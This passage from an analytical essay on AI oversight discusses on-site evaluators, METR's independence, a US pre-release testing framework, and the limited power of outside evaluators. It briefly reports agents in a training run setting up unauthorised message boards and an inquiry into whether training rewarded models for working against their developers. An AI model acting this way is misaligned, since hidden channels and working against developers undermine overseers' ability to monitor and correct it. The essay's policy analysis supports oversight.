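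Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, because the material then never has to leave the building. Casper and colleagues suggested secure research sites of this kind in 2024, together with legal penalties for leaks. Working on site may also make evaluators more dependent on the company, which supplies their computers and approves who can come in. OpenAI, for example, has to approve each member of Transluce's team.

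Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot do the job. Gyges says METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's own statement that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors represent an authority that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. I find this objection more important than the one about friendships, because stricter conflict-of-interest rules could deal with the friendships, but no rule that METR adopts can prevent Anthropic from ending its access.

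### Government testing before release

The US government has the authority these evaluators lack, but it discloses much less about how it uses that authority. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration is in practice licensing AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that knows the government can force it to withdraw a model may not regard the testing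 as voluntary.

*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without the framework's terms, outsiders cannot tell what officials test for, what result would stop a release, or whether developers have to provide any training data. They also cannot judge whether withdrawing a model corrected a real fault, or whether the fault was fixed before the model returned. METR's reports have large gaps, but they at least describe what METR examined.

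### Reporting without the power to compel

Embedded evaluators are well placed to notice faults, including in models that the public will never use. They can also trace the causes if their agreement allows it. The July investigation did not do this, but Apollo's new assignment includes finding out whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. If Apollo had saved versions of a model and the relevant data, it could look for when this behaviour first appeared.

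Outside evaluators cannot order a remedy, but they can recommend one, take a dispute to a company's board, or publish their findings and hope that publicity works, as it did for the face-analysis audits. Those audits could be repeated by anyone because they relied on public photographs. When a study's main evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot repeat it, and the company can dispute the findings while withholding the evidence that would settle the argument.

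Regulators could use their legal powers to act on what evaluators find. The European Commission, which is investigating the 2026 incidents, can demand documents from developers, and it could use a public report to decide which ones to request. This would work best if evaluators were free to give regulators their unredacted findings. Much depends on what each company has agreed to, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators but does not require them to admit any.

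The developer still has to fix the problems that evaluators find, though Goodfire's findings are meant to help OpenAI's researchers do so. To check a fix, evaluators need to return afterwards with access to the new model and its records. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run may come sooner, and METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. If agents in that run had again set up unauthorised message boards, METR would have a good chance of finding them, but OpenAI would decide whether to stop the training.
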